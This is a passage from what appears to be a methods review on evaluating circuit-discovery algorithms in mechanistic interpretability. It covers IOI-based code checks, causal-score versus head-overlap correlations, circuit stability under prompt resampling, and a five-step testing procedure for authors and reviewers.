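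Another weakness of all these tests is that the remaining components receive inputs they would not normally get. Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs of circuits in which the worse circuit had the better faithfulness score, then restored the original values on some of the replaced connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring very few connections was enough, typically about 17. The search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair, which made a correction easier to find, but each correction also had to work on new prompts.

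### IOI as a check of the code

Seth and colleagues used IOI to check six of CircuitKIT's algorithms, and reported causal scores beside the overlap with the published heads. Algorithms with more overlap mostly had higher recovery under patching, with a rank correlation of 0.77. CD-T was the clear exception, with no overlap but 89% recovery. When the replacement values were zeros, the correlation was −0.32. These correlations come from one run each of only six algorithms, three of which are closely related.

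Reporting both causal scores and overlap with the published heads makes IOI more useful for debugging. Low scores on both, as ACDC had, suggest a problem with the set-up. Good causal scores without overlap, as CD-T had, are a reason to examine what the method selected. This check should not require a method to find every published head. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that no single combination of method and measure recovers the full IOI circuit.

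Seth and colleagues also ran EAP-IG on IOI and Greater-Than in six models. Recovery under patching was at least 91% in all twelve cases, but scores under zero ablation ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. The high recovery is less impressive because the circuits are large. In Llama-3.2-1B, the IOI circuit kept 371 of 528 components, or 70%. In Gemma-2-2B, the IOI circuit recovered 100% of the behaviour but scored only 1.2 times as high as a random circuit of the same size.

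Good causal scores also do not guarantee that a circuit is useful. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of the components in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using ten methods to choose which to keep. Methods with higher recovery under patching tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy on yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This result covers one task in one model, but researchers who want to use circuits for pruning should test pruning directly.

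### How much the circuit changes between runs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and ran EAP-IG on each sample, testing IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.56. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, so a method that looks stable on IOI in GPT-2 small may not be stable in a larger model.

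Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and with EAP it was often larger than the mean.

Changing the settings of the search also produced very different circuits. On IOI in the instruction-tuned Llama, some settings gave circuits that shared less than a fifth of their edges with the most typical one. But these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they are weak evidence of how much good circuits would vary.

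Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples. Such a threshold should take account of the circuit's size. If two random circuits each keep a share f of the components, their expected Jaccard index is about

f / (2 − f)

The baseline is 0.54 for f = 0.7 and 0.005 for f = 0.01. Seth and colleagues' indices of 0.80 to 0.92 should therefore be compared with a high baseline, at least for circuits as large as the one in Llama. They also come from only three samples per case.

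### A testing procedure

Once the code works on IOI, an author can run the following tests, and a reviewer can ask for them.

1. **Fix the counterfactual prompts, the replacement values and the measure before running the search.** This catches results that depend on a favourable choice of settings. In a circuit that Seth and colleagues found for refusing harmful requests, patching recovered 85% of the behaviour. With zeros outside the circuit, the same circuit favoured complying. If there is a good reason to use two kinds of ablation, report both.

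2. **Compare every circuit with random circuits of the same size.** This catches circuits that score well because they are large or because the test is easy, as in Gemma. Report the range of the random scores as well as their average.

3. **Hold out names, objects and wordings.** Use some for the search and others for the test, including paraphrases. This catches a circuit that depends on particular words or on one template. Score the model's right and wrong answers separately too, to catch a circuit that does the task better than the model does.

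4. **Add a task that relies on MLPs, then a larger model.** Gupta and colleagues found that replacing the first MLP's output in GPT-2 small changed the answer on 99.9% of IOI sentences, compared with an average of 2.8% for the published heads. A task such as subject–verb agreement catches a method that leaves out the input to this MLP, as EAP did. The larger model catches methods that work only in GPT-2 small, or that take too long to run elsewhere. Where possible, run one task in both models so that a failure has a clear cause. The MIB benchmark already provides several suitable combinations.

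5. **Repeat the search on resampled prompts and with different random seeds, and report the spread.** This catches a lead over another method that comes from one lucky run, and a circuit whose edges change with the sample. Report how much the causal scores vary as well as the edges, since circuits with different edges can still behave alike.
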